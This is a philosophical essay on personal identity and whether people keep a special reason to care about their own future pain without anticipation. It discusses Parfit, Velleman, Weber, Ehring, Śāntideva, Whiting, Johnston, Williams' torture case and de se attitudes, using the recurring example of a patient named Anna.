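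Velleman thinks anticipation can work similarly in the other direction. When Anna pictures the drill, the picture leaves traces, such as a memory of having pictured it or a mood that colours the morning. She pictures the pain as it will feel to whoever has those traces, so she doesn't have to specify who that is. Intentions work this way as well. If she intends to leave at half past eight, the person who is to leave is whoever finds herself with that intention at half past eight. Weber summarises the resulting account as follows. A person anticipates having an experience if and only if:

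- they imagine having it from the inside;
- the experience contains a causal trace of the act of anticipating it; and
- the causal process, without any stipulation by the person, settles whose experience it is.

Fission causes trouble here because Anna's picture of tomorrow leaves traces in two people. She can't aim it simply at the experience that will follow, since two experiences will. Velleman thinks she has to choose Lefty or Righty first, which turns her anticipation into mere imagination, like imagining being Napoleon. He concludes that fission would leave him without real future selves. Borrowing a phrase from Bernard Williams, he says that his dealings with his successors would always involve "one thought too many", about which successor he had in mind. So he rejects Parfit's view that nothing is missing. Lefty would have no such problem looking back, because her memories lead back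 to only one person.

Weber's own account does without both identity and causal traces. On this phenomenal account, a person anticipates having an experience if and only if:

- they imagine having it from the inside, in a world otherwise much like the one they believe they live in;
- they assume that it lies in their future; and
- they assume that it is phenomenally continuous with their current experiences.

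Weber's account of phenomenal continuity relies on work by Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne. During a long toothache, each moment of pain runs into the next, and the person experiences neighbouring moments together. A chain of such overlaps makes up a stream of consciousness. Dreamless sleep breaks the chain, so the definition needs something else to connect Monday's stream to Tuesday's. For Dainton and Bayne, the two streams are continuous because Anna's brain could have gone on producing experience all night, and that experience would have filled the gap smoothly. Nothing similar connects her stream to Leo's.

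Another flu shot goes to a man Weber calls Amnesiac. A brain zap will erase all of Weber's memories, beliefs and character traits but leave his stream of consciousness running, and the man who results will get the injection. Weber thinks he can anticipate it. The three accounts give these answers to whether he can anticipate each shot:

| Whose flu shot? | Identity account | Velleman's account | Phenomenal account |
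|---|---|---|---|
| His own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| His daughter's | No | No | No |
| Lefty's | No | No | Yes |
| Biden's, if he thinks he is Biden | No | No | Yes |
| Amnesiac's | Only if Amnesiac is still Weber | No | Yes |

Weber designed the phenomenal account to match his judgements about these cases, and it matches all of them. Some of these judgements are more secure than others. For example, Velleman could say that the man who thinks he is Biden is picturing the morning of whoever wakes up in his own bed but has the details wrong, just as someone can misplace a memory. That would explain the man's dread as well as the phenomenal account does.

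Amnesiac is harder for Velleman, because the zap wipes out every trace of the earlier anticipation. In Weber's everyday example, a pianist looks forward to playing a Bach fugue tomorrow and imagines being completely absorbed in it. If he is, the experience may be exactly what it would have been if he had never looked forward to it, but he still anticipated it. Weber also points out that some anticipated experiences never happen. If the dentist sends Anna home, the pain she dreaded never occurs, so it can't contain any trace of her dread.

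### Can Anna look forward to being Lefty?

*Fission and anticipating having an experience* explains that Velleman's account threatens Parfit's whole argument if prudential concern consists partly in being able to anticipate. Anna then couldn't have this concern for Lefty or Righty, so fission would no longer show that concern can extend beyond identity. The paper's first reply is that even someone who accepts Velleman's account should make an exception for some variants of fission.

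Weber reports that the philosopher Douglas Ehring built several such elaborate cases in a 2021 book on survival. Ehring thinks a person could anticipate both successors' experiences if those experiences were identical or always alternated. If Lefty slept whenever Righty was awake, for example, Anna could picture whatever experience occurs at nine tomorrow, and only one successor would be having an experience then.

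Ehring and Weber agree that a person facing ordinary fission can anticipate either successor's experiences one at a time. They disagree about why nobody can anticipate both together. Ehring says it is because Lefty's experiences may be incompatible with Righty's. Weber thinks the problem would remain even if the experiences were exactly alike, because picturing both would mean simulating a divided consciousness, which people can't do. This fits Bensinger's advice to anticipate both experiences, as long as Anna pictures them separately.

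Ehring and Weber also doubt that a deliberate choice of subject spoils anticipation. If Anna pictures a root canal and tells herself that it is hers, the addition is redundant, but she is still anticipating the root canal. Weber argues that in the fission case she doesn't need to stipulate whom she is picturing. If the machine will tattoo "Lefty" on Lefty's left arm, Anna can picture waking up and finding the tattoo there. That image, together with her beliefs about the machine, determines that she is anticipating Lefty's morning.

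Velleman could answer that Anna already chooses Lefty when she chooses to picture the tattoo. That's true, but she makes choices like this all the time. When she thinks about tomorrow, she can picture the waiting room, the drill or the tram home, and having to choose one doesn't make her dread of the drill any less real. Velleman is right that fission would add a new kind of choice, between people as well as moments, but that seems more like an inconvenience than the loss of a future.

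Otsuka (2018), in *Personal identity, substantial change, and the significance of becoming*, also thinks it is rational to anticipate the experiences of a fission successor. But he denies that it is rational to anticipate those of a replica, so accepting that one can rationally anticipate Lefty's experiences doesn't commit anyone to accepting the same about the copy on Mars.

### Does anticipation justify concern?

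The Biden case seems to show that anticipation isn't enough to justify prudential concern. Weber holds that the deluded man can anticipate Biden's flu shot, yet the man has no special reason to look after Biden. Weber replies that the man's concern is reasonable given his beliefs, although it isn't what he objectively ought to feel. For that, his anticipation would have to be informed, meaning that the future experiences really are phenomenally continuous with his present ones. Anna's anticipation of Lefty's morning and her anticipation of Righty's are both informed, so Weber concludes that she ought to be prudentially concerned about both.

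Weber explains this by the special urgency that a person's current experiences have for them. Anna feels only her own toothache directly. Because Lefty's pain will continue Anna's experience, Weber argues, it will be as urgent then as her pain is now, so she should care about it in advance. But Leo's pain will be just as urgent to Leo. Lefty's pain differs from Leo's in being continuous with Anna's experience, and the urgency doesn't explain why that continuity should give Anna a special reason to care.

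The sufficiency claim is also less informative than it looks. Informed anticipation consists of a picture plus a true assumption of continuity, and Weber thinks the continuity justifies the concern. So Anna has a reason for concern whenever she has informed anticipation, but the picture contributes nothing to the justification.

That is why Weber can deny that anticipation is necessary. His main examples are the blind man who will gain sight and the person who will gain echolocation. They can't imagine the new sense but clearly survive, and Weber assumes that surviving as someone is enough to justify prudential concern for them. (He notes that this may fail if people are simply animals, since a person might have no reason to care about their own permanently unconscious body.)

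The blind man's concern may depend on his still being able to imagine the needle. A purer case would be a morning in which nothing he experiences resembles anything he has felt before. Weber's reasoning would still apply, because a stream can lead into an experience that its owner can't picture. The man would only need to know whether the experience would be good or bad. It's harder to have a firm intuition about this case, though, because he would have so little idea of what he was protecting himself from.

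It is unclear how many real people are in this position. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that prospective parents don't know what it is like to be a parent. Weber wonders whether they can't imagine it or just find it very hard. He compares two painters trying to reproduce a scene they can't see. One has all the right colours but too vague a description of the scene, and the other lacks a colour in the scene and can't mix it. Prospective parents may be like the first painter, whereas the blind man is like the second.

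Velleman could reply that access to a future person's point of view is what matters, and that he thinks intentions provide it as well as pictures do. The blind man can intend to roll up his sleeve in the morning, and the sighted man will find himself with that intention and carry it out. So Weber's cases show that concern doesn't require picturing the future, but someone could still hold that it requires some first-personal link to it.

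### Which continuity matters?

For Parfit, that link is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character between a person at one time and a person at another. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, describes Parfit's Relation R as psychological connectedness and continuity with any cause, so a scanner and a radio signal could maintain it as well as a living brain. Velleman agrees that psychological continuity is a large part of what people care about, but he counts only links that, like memory, give one person first-personal access to another's point of view, so a trait that merely persists, such as stubbornness, wouldn't count.

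Weber argues against Parfit with three cases in which the two kinds of continuity come apart:

- Martians scan Weber in his sleep and build an atom-for-atom Duplicate on Mars. Duplicate has his psychology but isn't part of his stream of consciousness.
- An injection turns Weber into Zombie, who thinks and acts as before but feels nothing.
- The brain zap turns Weber into Amnesiac, who keeps the stream but loses all the psychology.

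Weber thinks only Amnesiac deserves his prudential concern. He would be sorry to hear that the Martians were going to torture Duplicate, but he wouldn't dread it as something he was going to feel. He might want Zombie to finish his book and support his family, but anyone else with the same abilities would do.

The Zombie case doesn't help decide between the two views. Zombie can't feel pain, so there is no pain for Weber to be concerned about, whichever relation justifies concern. A defender of psychological continuity could also require the successor to be conscious without changing the rest of the view.

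The Duplicate case depends on Weber's assumption that phenomenal continuity requires the same neural architecture to continue. This makes his view vulnerable to an argument that Parfit used against the importance of identity. Suppose all of Anna's brain cells have a fatal defect, and surgeons can replace them with healthy replicas. They can replace a hundredth of her brain in each of a hundred operations, or remove all the cells and then insert all the replicas. Either way, she ends up with the same new cells in the same places. If identity depends on the brain, as Parfit assumes here, she survives only the gradual replacement. But he can't believe that the order in which surgeons remove and insert cells could matter in itself, so he concludes that it doesn't matter whether she survives.

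If Anna is unconscious throughout, Weber's assumption suggests that she should dread the patient's next toothache after the gradual replacement but not after the sudden one. Weber could answer that during the gradual replacement, something in Anna's skull could always have continued her stream of consciousness. That difference is real, but nobody would ever feel it, because phenomenal continuity across any period of unconsciousness depends on what the brain could have done rather than on what anyone experienced.

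Weber's best argument uses a case called Amnesiac, which comes from Williams. Williams noticed in 1970 that people react differently depending on how one tells the story. In the third person, the victim of the brain zap seems to have stopped existing. But if someone tells me that I will lose all my memories and then be tortured, I still fear the torture. Parfit thought I shouldn't be egoistically concerned about the person who will be tortured. Weber argues that Parfit thought this because he saw only a physical link between me and that person, and was already convinced that a physical link couldn't justify concern. According to Weber, Parfit overlooked the unbroken stream of consciousness connecting us, which is no more mysterious than the continuity of a toothache that lasts all afternoon.

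The two may be partly talking about different things. In a footnote to *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit separates what gives people reason for special concern about their future from what makes survival good, and says that they coincide in his examples. They don't seem to coincide in Amnesiac's case. Anna could dread Amnesiac's root canal and still think that Amnesiac's long and happy life would give her almost nothing she wants from survival, since Amnesiac wouldn't know Leo or care about any of her plans. Phenomenal continuity seems to fit dread of pain better, while psychological continuity seems to fit plans and attachments better, and a replica might serve those perfectly well.

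Either kind of continuity has to run forward in time. Otherwise, as Weber points out, Lefty would be continuous with Righty by way of the original person and should be prudentially concerned about Righty. Suppose the machine in the button case divides Anna instead of copying her. Before the division, she should dread both pains and hope that A will push, because both A's stream and B's continue hers. Afterwards, A has no prudential reason to spare B, because A's stream doesn't lead into B's. On this view both attitudes are justified, but Anna's plan still conflicts with A's choice.

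### What this means for removing anticipation

If Weber is right, losing the capacity to anticipate wouldn't remove Anna's reason to care about tomorrow. She could no longer picture the drill, but the pain would still be part of her stream of consciousness, so she would have as much reason as before to ask for sedation. On Velleman's view, she would still have future selves as long as she could form intentions. Without that ability, there would be nobody tomorrow whom she could think of as "me" in the way he thinks matters.

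Weber thinks phenomenal continuity probably depends on physical facts, so on his view Anna can give up the further-fact belief and still have good reason to dread the drill.

Anticipation now looks less important to choice. Suppose Anna isn't sure whether a teleporter would preserve her stream of consciousness. Picturing her arrival on Mars won't tell her, because on the phenomenal account the picture counts as anticipation only if she already assumes that the experience there will continue her own. So her answer to "what will I experience?" reflects a belief about continuity she already held. She could make the same decision by consulting that belief directly or writing it into a rule.

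Removing the priority would be a bigger step, since it would mean ignoring a reason that Weber thinks Anna has. But he doesn't estimate how much that reason should weigh against Leo's pain or a stranger's. He also assumes that a future person at least sometimes deserves one's prudential concern, which Ehring and others deny. Anna can keep her reason to care after losing the ability to picture the drill only if she has such a reason now.

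## What reasons to care about one's own future remain without anticipation?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considered two answers to whether Anna has a special reason to care about tomorrow, and admitted that he couldn't refute either. Both start from the reductionist view that a person's survival just consists in physical and psychological continuity, with no further fact. The extreme claim is that nobody therefore has any reason to be specially concerned about their own future. The moderate claim is that psychological continuity can supply such a reason by itself.

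Parfit also raised the possibility that only a further fact could justify anticipating one's own pain, in which case reductionists should perhaps stop anticipating it. If the extreme claim is true, Anna never had a reason for special concern about her own future, so she would lose none by stopping. If the moderate claim is true, she would still have a reason to look after herself, and it would be worth knowing what kind.

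### No further fact, no reason

The extreme claim is an old worry. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked why, if the self is only a series of feelings, one part of the series should care more about another part of it than about any other series. Richard Swinburne claimed that continuity has no value in itself, so if identity consists of nothing more, people ought to be indifferent to whether they live or die. Swinburne believed in the further fact and rejected reductionism, but Parfit found similar claims in two reductionists, John Perry and Milton Wachsberg, so people who make the extreme claim aren't always arguing against reductionism.

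Parfit's argument begins by supposing that there is a further fact about personal identity. He is about to divide, and this fact will make him Righty. Lefty will have all of Parfit's memories, will claim to be Parfit, and may come between Parfit and the woman he loves. Once Parfit is Righty, he could rationally hope that Lefty soon dies. But he could rationally hope for this before the division too, which suggests that he has no special reason to care about Lefty, however continuous the two of them are.

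Now suppose that the further fact will make him neither of them. He still has reasons to want one of the two to live a full life as his stand-in, because that person could finish his book and comfort the woman he loves. But if the stand-in will suffer a pain that doesn't delay the book and that the woman never hears about, an egoist seems to have no special reason to mind it.

Someone who believes in the further fact can plausibly say that continuity without it gives no reason for special concern about one's own future. If they then become a reductionist, they can keep that opinion and conclude that nobody has such a reason. When Parfit argues that being replaced by a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, they can reply that ordinary survival must then be about as bad as being replaced by a replica.

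Parfit once tried to block this conclusion with an analogy. While people believe in the further fact, it is like the sun, and the continuities are like a moon in the daytime sky. When they stop believing in it, the sun sets, and the moon may then be the brightest thing there is. He later accepted that Swinburne could answer that night is not day. He also gave up the argument that continuity must matter because nobody could plan or even think without it. Swinburne could agree that continuity is very important to someone who also has the further fact, and still deny that continuity is enough without that fact.

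The weak point is the assumption that the further fact would have given Anna a reason. Hummel (2018), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, proposes challenging it as one of two ways to resist the extreme claim. Suppose Anna has a soul that will be in the dentist's chair tomorrow. Why should she care about the pain it will feel? She could answer that the pain will be hers, but a reductionist can give the same answer, and it isn't clear what the soul has added. The two views then justify special concern equally well, but perhaps neither does. Hummel therefore also needs the other reply, that people's relations to their future selves are worth caring about in their own right.

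*Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival* argues that the unimportance of identity doesn't follow from reductionism, and that Parfit needs a far more contentious assumption about which material things exist. If that is right, Anna could deny that there is a further fact and still hold that she should care about the woman in the chair because that woman will be her.

Parfit knew of no argument that establishes the moderate claim. The most natural attempt compares a person's future self to their child. Anna has good reason to be specially concerned about her child Leo, and this reason doesn't come from a further fact of identity, so her relation to her future self could provide a reason too. But Parfit's extremist asks why she should care now about what will happen to Leo later. If she answers that she will still love him then, the extremist can ask why she should care now about what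 she will care about later. If she answers that Leo cares about his future, the extremist can ask why he should.

This reply implies that Anna has no special reason to care about Leo's future either, and most people would sooner doubt the extremist's demand for a deeper reason than accept that. But this objection doesn't answer Parfit's other doubt about the comparison, which is that Anna doesn't anticipate Leo's pain, however much it distresses her. If her relation to her future self is like her relation to Leo, it may justify only the kind of concern she has for Leo.

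None of this shows that people would stop caring. Parfit was less concerned about his own future after he became a reductionist, but the thought of being in great pain later would still have distressed him far more than the thought of a stranger in great pain. He thought that concentrating hard on the arguments might briefly suppress this concern, but that it would soon return, because animals without it would have been less likely to pass on their genes. He thought this explanation didn't settle whether the concern is justified. But it does mean that the fact that everyone has the concern isn't evidence that it is justified, since people would have it even if nothing justified it.

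### Ehring's nihilism about survival

Parfit called the extreme claim defensible. In *What Matters in Survival*, Ehring (2021) argues for a stronger claim, Survival Nihilism, which holds that no relation to a future person, not even identity, gives anyone a basic reason for prudential concern. He allows that people generally have motivating reasons for it, meaning that something moves them to care, and perhaps also indirect reasons. For example, Anna might have an indirect reason to protect tomorrow's Anna if her son Leo will need her.

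One of his arguments, the triviality argument, depends on causation coming in degrees. The idea seems to be that causes connect today's Anna with tomorrow's, that this connection can be stronger or weaker, and that a trivial difference in its strength can't determine whether a person has a reason for special concern. In *The Non-Triviality Principle and Objections to Its Application*, a chapter of the same book, he rejects six objections. One is that the relation that matters also varies in strength. Anna's reason could then fade gradually as the causal link weakens, instead of vanishing at some arbitrary point. This looks like the natural reply for a defender of the moderate claim.

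Another objection appeals to internalism about reasons, the view that what a person has reason to do depends on what they already want. An internalist can say that Anna has a reason to avoid tomorrow's pain because she wants to avoid it, and that no relation to her future self has to justify this want. Ehring doesn't think this defeats his argument. Even if it does, Anna could say very little to someone who doesn't care about their own future, since on this view that person would have no such reason.

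According to the book's *Epilogue*, if Survival Nihilism is true, we must reject rational egoism, the theory that each person ought to do what is best for themselves. Ehring also considers a practical defence of self-concern, on which people should keep looking after their own futures because the practice is useful. He suggests that this wouldn't give anyone even a derivative reason to care about a future person on the grounds that the person will be them. This seems too strong. A lifeguard has a reason to watch her own stretch of beach first, though the swimmers there are no more important than the others, because the beach is safer if each lifeguard does this. Self-concern could be a similar division of labour. But a lifeguard should leave her stretch if someone is drowning just beyond it and nobody else is near, and people don't usually think that concern for their own pain should give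 way like this.

### From no special reason to equal reason

The lifeguard's attitude is close to the one that Śāntideva, an Indian Buddhist monk of about the eighth century, recommends in his poem the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*. Buddhists traditionally hold that the enduring self is an illusion. In *So It Goes*, Velleman tries to explain how such an illusion could arise. He suggests that a person who anticipates an experience confuses the self who is anticipating it with the self they imagine having it, so that one self seems to exist in full at both times.

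Śāntideva argues with an opponent who doesn't protect other people from suffering because their suffering doesn't hurt him. Śāntideva answers that the opponent's own future suffering doesn't hurt him now either, yet he protects himself from it. The opponent replies that he will be the one who suffers. Śāntideva calls this a mistake, because one being dies and a different one is born, and a series of mental states is no more a real thing than a queue is. The opponent then says that whoever has a pain should deal with it. Śāntideva replies that the hand helps the foot even though the foot's pain isn't the hand's. He concludes that suffering has no owner, and that people should prevent it simply because it is suffering.

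We can set the reasoning out in four steps:

1. No enduring self owns any future pain.
2. So the fact that a pain will be "mine" gives me no special reason to prevent it.
3. There is reason to prevent pain, whoever has it.
4. So I have as much reason to prevent another person's pain as to prevent an equally bad pain of my own.

The extreme claim goes no further than the second step. That step treats all pains alike, but it would also be true if nobody had a reason to prevent any pain. Getting from "no special reason" to "equal reason" requires the third step. Śāntideva considers the question of why suffering should be prevented at all, and answers that nobody disputes that it should. But a consistent egoist disputes it. He agreed only that people should prevent *their own* suffering, and the second step removed his reason for believing that.

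So the third step needs its own support, and the best is probably what pain is like. Someone who touches a hot stove doesn't seem to work out whose hand it is before finding the pain bad, and if the badness is in the feeling, other people's pain should be bad too. Many people accept this without any argument about selves. Perry, for example, thinks according to Parfit that he has some reason to prevent a complete stranger's pain, and the same reason, but no more, to prevent his own when it wouldn't interfere with his projects.

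The move from the first step to the second is also doubtful, because it assumes that only an enduring self could make a pain specially mine, which defenders of the moderate claim deny. Similarly, a queue is nothing more than the people standing in it, but they still care who is next. If Śāntideva means only that persons are series of mental states, Anna can ask why she shouldn't favour her own series. If he means that there are no subjects of experience at all, it is hard to say what a pain is when nobody feels it.

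If Anna had only as much reason to prevent her own pain as a stranger's, her behaviour would change less than one might expect. She can easily arrange sedation for her own root canal and can do very little about most other people's, so she would still spend a good deal of time looking after herself. If she and a stranger faced equal pain and there was only one dose, she could still reasonably take it, but she would have more reason to give it to the stranger if the stranger's pain was going to last twice as long.

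### When is imprudence a mistake?

Parfit arrived at something similar without settling the dispute between the extreme and the moderate claims. Suppose the moderate claim is true. One of the relations that then gives Anna a reason for concern is psychological connectedness, the direct links of memory, intention and character between her and a future person. Connectedness weakens over the years. If she will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years, Parfit thinks that it can't be irrational for her to care less about the later one, because one of her two grounds for caring will hold to a lesser degree. (The other ground is continuity.)

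This differs from caring less about the future just because it is far away. Anna is about as connected to herself next month as to herself tomorrow, so she should care about both equally. But if Parfit is right, the standard theory of self-interest is false, because it requires a rational person to be equally concerned about every part of their future.

A defender of that theory can point out that all parts of Anna's future are equally hers. Parfit answers that this is true but trivial. In one sense, the birds outside his window are as much his relatives as his own children, since they all have a common ancestor, but nobody would conclude that he should leave the birds an equal share of his money.

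Parfit first argued more generally that a relation may always matter less when it holds to a lesser degree. He dropped this argument when Shelly Kagan objected that it begged the question, since connectedness in ordinary lives could be an exception. His replacement argument is more convincing for plans than for pain. By eighty, Anna may have forgotten everything she cares about at forty. This might be a good reason for her to care less at forty about the ambitions she will have at eighty, but it wouldn't make a toothache at eighty any milder. If Weber is right that phenomenal continuity grounds prudential concern, fading memories needn't weaken her reason to care about that toothache.

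Parfit's example is a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may give him an early and painful death. Parfit accepts that the boy may not be irrational but thinks everyone should still criticise him, so he proposes calling great imprudence morally wrong. He gives two reasons. The first is impartial. The boy makes the outcome worse by adding to the suffering in the world, and it's no excuse that he will be the one who suffers. This is the third step of Śāntideva's argument. The second is that people have special obligations to those who stand in certain relations to them, such as their children or patients, and may have such obligations to their future selves too.

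A person who gave up anticipation could accept both grounds. The evening before the root canal, Anna could book the sedation because it would be wrong to let anyone suffer when she could easily prevent it. But this gives her a duty to whoever will be in the chair, which isn't obviously the concern she started with.

### Pain in the last hour

To find out whether anything else supports that concern, we need a case without most of the ordinary reasons for self-care. Suppose Anna is now ninety. She has finished everything she meant to do, and Leo has grown up and said goodbye. It is nine o'clock, and she will die at noon. She will be in severe pain from eleven until noon unless she gets the hospital's only dose of a drug. A stranger in the next room will have exactly the same hour of pain without the drug. Nobody else will ever find out which of them got it or be affected by the outcome.

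Anna wants the drug for herself in particular. She would also pass Unger's test, because she would accept a few minutes of pain now to avoid the hour of pain at eleven. The wish that nobody suffer explains why she hopes there is a second dose, but not why, with only one, she hopes the nurse turns left into her room.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Trenton Merricks's book *Self and Identity* distinguishes the question of what it is for a future person to have what matters in survival for you from the question of which relation to that person explains why they have it. Many philosophers answer the first by saying that you can appropriately anticipate the person's experiences or have first-personal concern about them, and the second by appealing to psychological continuity. In the case of the last hour, we need a relation that would justify Anna's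 concern, not only a description of it.

Perry's 1976 paper *The Importance of Being Identical* proposed that the reason to care about one's own future comes from one's projects. In his opening example, which Hummel quotes, you hear that a truck will run someone over tomorrow and feel pity, then learn that the someone is you and feel quite different emotions. Perry explains much of the difference by what you want to get done. You are usually the person best placed to finish your book or bring up your child, because you will still have the plans and the motives tomorrow. If somebody else would do these things just as well, your projects would give you no more reason to value your own survival than theirs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Importance of Being Identical* (2005), lecture notes on this idea, compares survival to having biological eyes, which matter only for the sight they provide. A person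 who could see equally well with artificial eyes would have little reason to miss the biological ones.

Perry's account works well for most of Anna's life and doesn't require anticipation, since a person who never pictured the future could still keep herself healthy for the sake of her work. But at ninety she has no work left for the pain to interrupt, so the account gives her the same reason to prevent it as she has to prevent the stranger's. Counting "not being in pain at eleven" as one of her projects doesn't help, because the account would then explain her wish to avoid the pain by citing that same wish, and it wouldn't explain why she has more reason to adopt that project than to adopt the stranger's relief. The same difficulty appears in the MIT notes' example of a parent who dreads their own future pain but dreads only vicariously the pain their children will have after the parent's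 death.

Jennifer Whiting's model, from *Friends and Future Selves* (1986), does better on this point. It compares concern for one's future selves with concern for friends. Caring about each other is part of what makes people friends, so they don't first establish the friendship and then find a reason to care. Whiting argued that, in the same way, a person's concern for a future self is part of what makes that self theirs. Friendship doesn't depend on projects. If a friend of Anna's were dying in the next room, with nothing left to do, Anna would still want her in particular to have the drug. So the model can explain why Anna favours the woman in her own bed at eleven over a stranger.

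Whiting's model also explains why this preference has limits. If Leo were in the next room, Anna might well give him the dose. But the model leaves out what she would feel afterward. She would be glad that Leo was comfortable but still afraid of eleven o'clock. People suffer with and for their friends, but they don't expect to feel their friends' pain. The extreme claim was about a special concern for one's own future that differs in kind from concern for others, whereas Whiting's model justifies concern for one's own future by treating it as the same kind of concern.

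People who don't care about their own future also pose a difficulty. If concern helps to create the relation, someone who feels none for her own last hour may have no special reason to start. Perhaps Anna has always thought of the dying old woman as a stranger, as the boy who smokes thinks of himself at sixty. A friend can drift away without being irrational, but most people would think Anna was making a mistake if she refused a free drug because she and the woman at eleven had drifted apart. On this model, her only mistake would be the impersonal one of letting somebody suffer.

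In *Self-Interest and Interest in Selves*, also from 1986, Susan Wolf argued that people care about whole persons, rather than stretches of closely connected experience, because the lives of persons are worth caring about, not because of metaphysics. Someone who treats their whole life as one thing can make long commitments and learn from their mistakes. A person who cared less about each later self as the connections weakened would probably have a worse life. This is a good answer to Parfit's discount rate. It would give Anna at forty a reason to care about herself at ninety, even if she expected to have changed a great deal.

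The value of her life as a whole gives Anna less reason to favour herself in her last hour. Her life will be slightly worse as a whole if it ends in agony, but so will the stranger's. That is a reason for everyone to want both lives to end well, and it doesn't by itself justify Anna's preference for her own. Wolf could say that people lead better lives if each gives priority to their own. That is probably true of habits formed over decades, but on her last morning Anna has no decades left for the habit to benefit. Her preference would be the last exercise of a useful habit, much as in Ehring's practical defence.

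Mark Johnston denied that self-concern needed a new basis. In papers of 1992 and 1997, he argued that ordinary people's concern for themselves, their friends and their families never depended on a theory about deep further facts, so finding out that there are no such facts gives them no reason to abandon it. He also argued against the claim that identity can matter only if the lower-level facts it consists in matter by themselves. If physics is right, everything people value consists in the behaviour of particles, and no movement of a particle matters in itself. By that reasoning nothing would matter, so the reasoning must be flawed.

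The most direct explanation of why Anna wants the drug is that the pain will be hers. That is a good reason, as it was before anyone asked about souls. Johnston's argument also shifts the burden of proof, because the extremist has to show that self-concern depends on a false belief. Parfit's division argument shows only that people who hold the belief can defensibly say so. Others may never have held it, or may have held it as a picture that did nothing to support their concern.

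Johnston's defence is weaker against someone who asks why it should matter so much that a pain is hers. He can say that justification has to stop somewhere and that this is a reasonable place. The extremist would stop earlier, at the badness of pain, and can claim to need one fewer assumption. Copying is also a problem for a defence that relies on ordinary practice, since people have no established practice for dealing with it. Johnston thought that people could reasonably extend their concern to both products of a division, as an unusual exception, without concluding that identity is unimportant in all other cases.

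### Williams's torture case

Anna's last hour still has a lot in common with the rest of her life. She will remember Leo at eleven o'clock, and she will have the same character. Bernard Williams's 1970 paper *The Self and the Future*, from which Weber took Amnesiac, contains a case in which the person loses both their memories and their character.

In the first version of Williams's story, two people go through a process that gives each body the memories and character that used to belong to the other. Beforehand, the experimenter announces that one of the resulting people will receive a large sum of money and the other will be tortured, and asks each person to choose, selfishly, who gets which. It seems sensible for each to want the money to go to the other body, as though they were about to swap bodies.

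In the second version, someone tells me that I am going to be tortured tomorrow, and I am frightened. He adds that by then I won't remember being told this. That doesn't reassure me, because I could forget a warning about an accident and still have the accident. Next he says that I will have forgotten everything I now remember, then that I will have a different set of apparent memories, and finally that these will exactly fit another person's past. Nothing he says seems to give me a reason to stop being afraid. If anything, I now have more to fear. But this is only one half of the first story, told to the person whose body will be tortured. Williams was not sure which choice would be wise.

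Suppose that Anna will get Amnesiac's brain zap at five to eleven, and that the woman in the bed will then be in agony until noon. If Anna is still afraid, most attempts to justify her fear no longer apply. Perry's account depends on projects, and none will remain. The woman will know nothing of Anna and share none of her attachments, so it would be odd to call her a friend. The connectedness that Parfit's moderate claim relies on will also be gone, which is why he thought such a fear unjustified.

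The fear may be a mistake produced by the word "you" in the second story. The man tells me that *I* will be tortured, and I go on believing him while he takes away everything that might have made it true. If he had described a body that would wake up with someone else's mind, I might have felt only pity. But this doesn't show that we should trust the first story instead, because it could mislead people too. It encourages them to think of minds as things that can move from one body to another, when all that has happened is that two brains have each changed drastically.

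Weber can still point to the unbroken stream of consciousness, and Johnston could say that the same human being will be lying there. Each can therefore give Anna a reason to want the drug for herself that doesn't require her to imagine anything. But neither gives an argument that would persuade someone who sees that the stream or the human being continues and still asks, as Sidgwick did, why that should matter more than the stranger's hour next door.

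The nurse might ask Anna why the dose should go to her. If Anna had lost the ability to anticipate, she could say that the pain would be very bad, and the nurse would answer that it would be just as bad for the patient in the next room. Anna could then say that it was going to be *her* pain. The nurse could write this down as "Anna Lind would prefer Anna Lind to have the dose". Whether the note would leave anything out depends on whether what Anna wants can be said without the word "her".

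## Can self-interested preferences be restated without the first person?

The nurse's note is enough for the nurse, who knows which patient is Anna Lind, and for Anna, as long as she remembers her name. But suppose the pain has confused her so much that she can't tell whether she is Anna Lind or the patient next door. She could read the note, agree that it is all true, and still not know whether to hope that the nurse acts on it. She wants the dose to come to *her*. If another description could replace "her" and still express what she wants, a person who stopped asking what they would experience could keep their self-interest and state it in different words.

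### One world, two positions

The confused patient's wish is self-locating, so it takes the form u(i, t, w) and can rank the two patients' positions within one world. Let w be the world in which Anna Lind gets the drug. Suppose being Anna at eleven o'clock in w is worth 0 and being the other patient is worth −10. The confused patient knows w is the actual world but thinks she is equally likely to be either patient, so her expected value is ½ × 0 + ½ × (−10) = −5. When she reads "Anna Lind" on her wristband, it rises to 0. An impersonal preference u(w) cannot represent this as good news, because she is in the same world as before.

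David Lewis's 1979 paper *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* describes an extreme version of this idea. Two gods live in the same world and know every fact about it that anyone could state without "I". One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and like Anna with the clinic's schedule, neither could find out from any further fact about the world.

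Replacing "I" with a name doesn't work either, as the philosopher Daniel Nolan explains in *Selfless Desires* (2005). Two amnesiacs, D and E, wake up in identical hospital wards and hear that D faces hours of painful surgery. Each hopes that he isn't D. E gets his wish and D doesn't, so they must be hoping for something that can come true for one and not the other. But if we replace "I" with their names, D is hoping that D isn't D, which can't come true for anybody, and E is hoping that E isn't D, which is bound to be true.

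John Perry's example, also from 1979, shows how this bears on action. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he realised that it was in his own trolley. He argued that no description of the shopper can replace "I" in the belief that made him stop, because he could have believed that the person who fitted the description was making a mess without realising that he fitted it himself. Even believing "John Perry is making a mess" would not have made him stop if he had forgotten his name.

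### Is "I" special?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny this in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). They think people often fail to realise that two names or descriptions pick out the same thing, and that cases like Perry's are instances of this general failure. Suppose Anna wants to thank the surgeon who treated Leo, and this surgeon is sitting opposite her on the tram. Anna says nothing until she realises that the woman opposite is Leo's surgeon. She has learned that two descriptions fit one person, and on this view Perry learned the same kind of thing in the supermarket.

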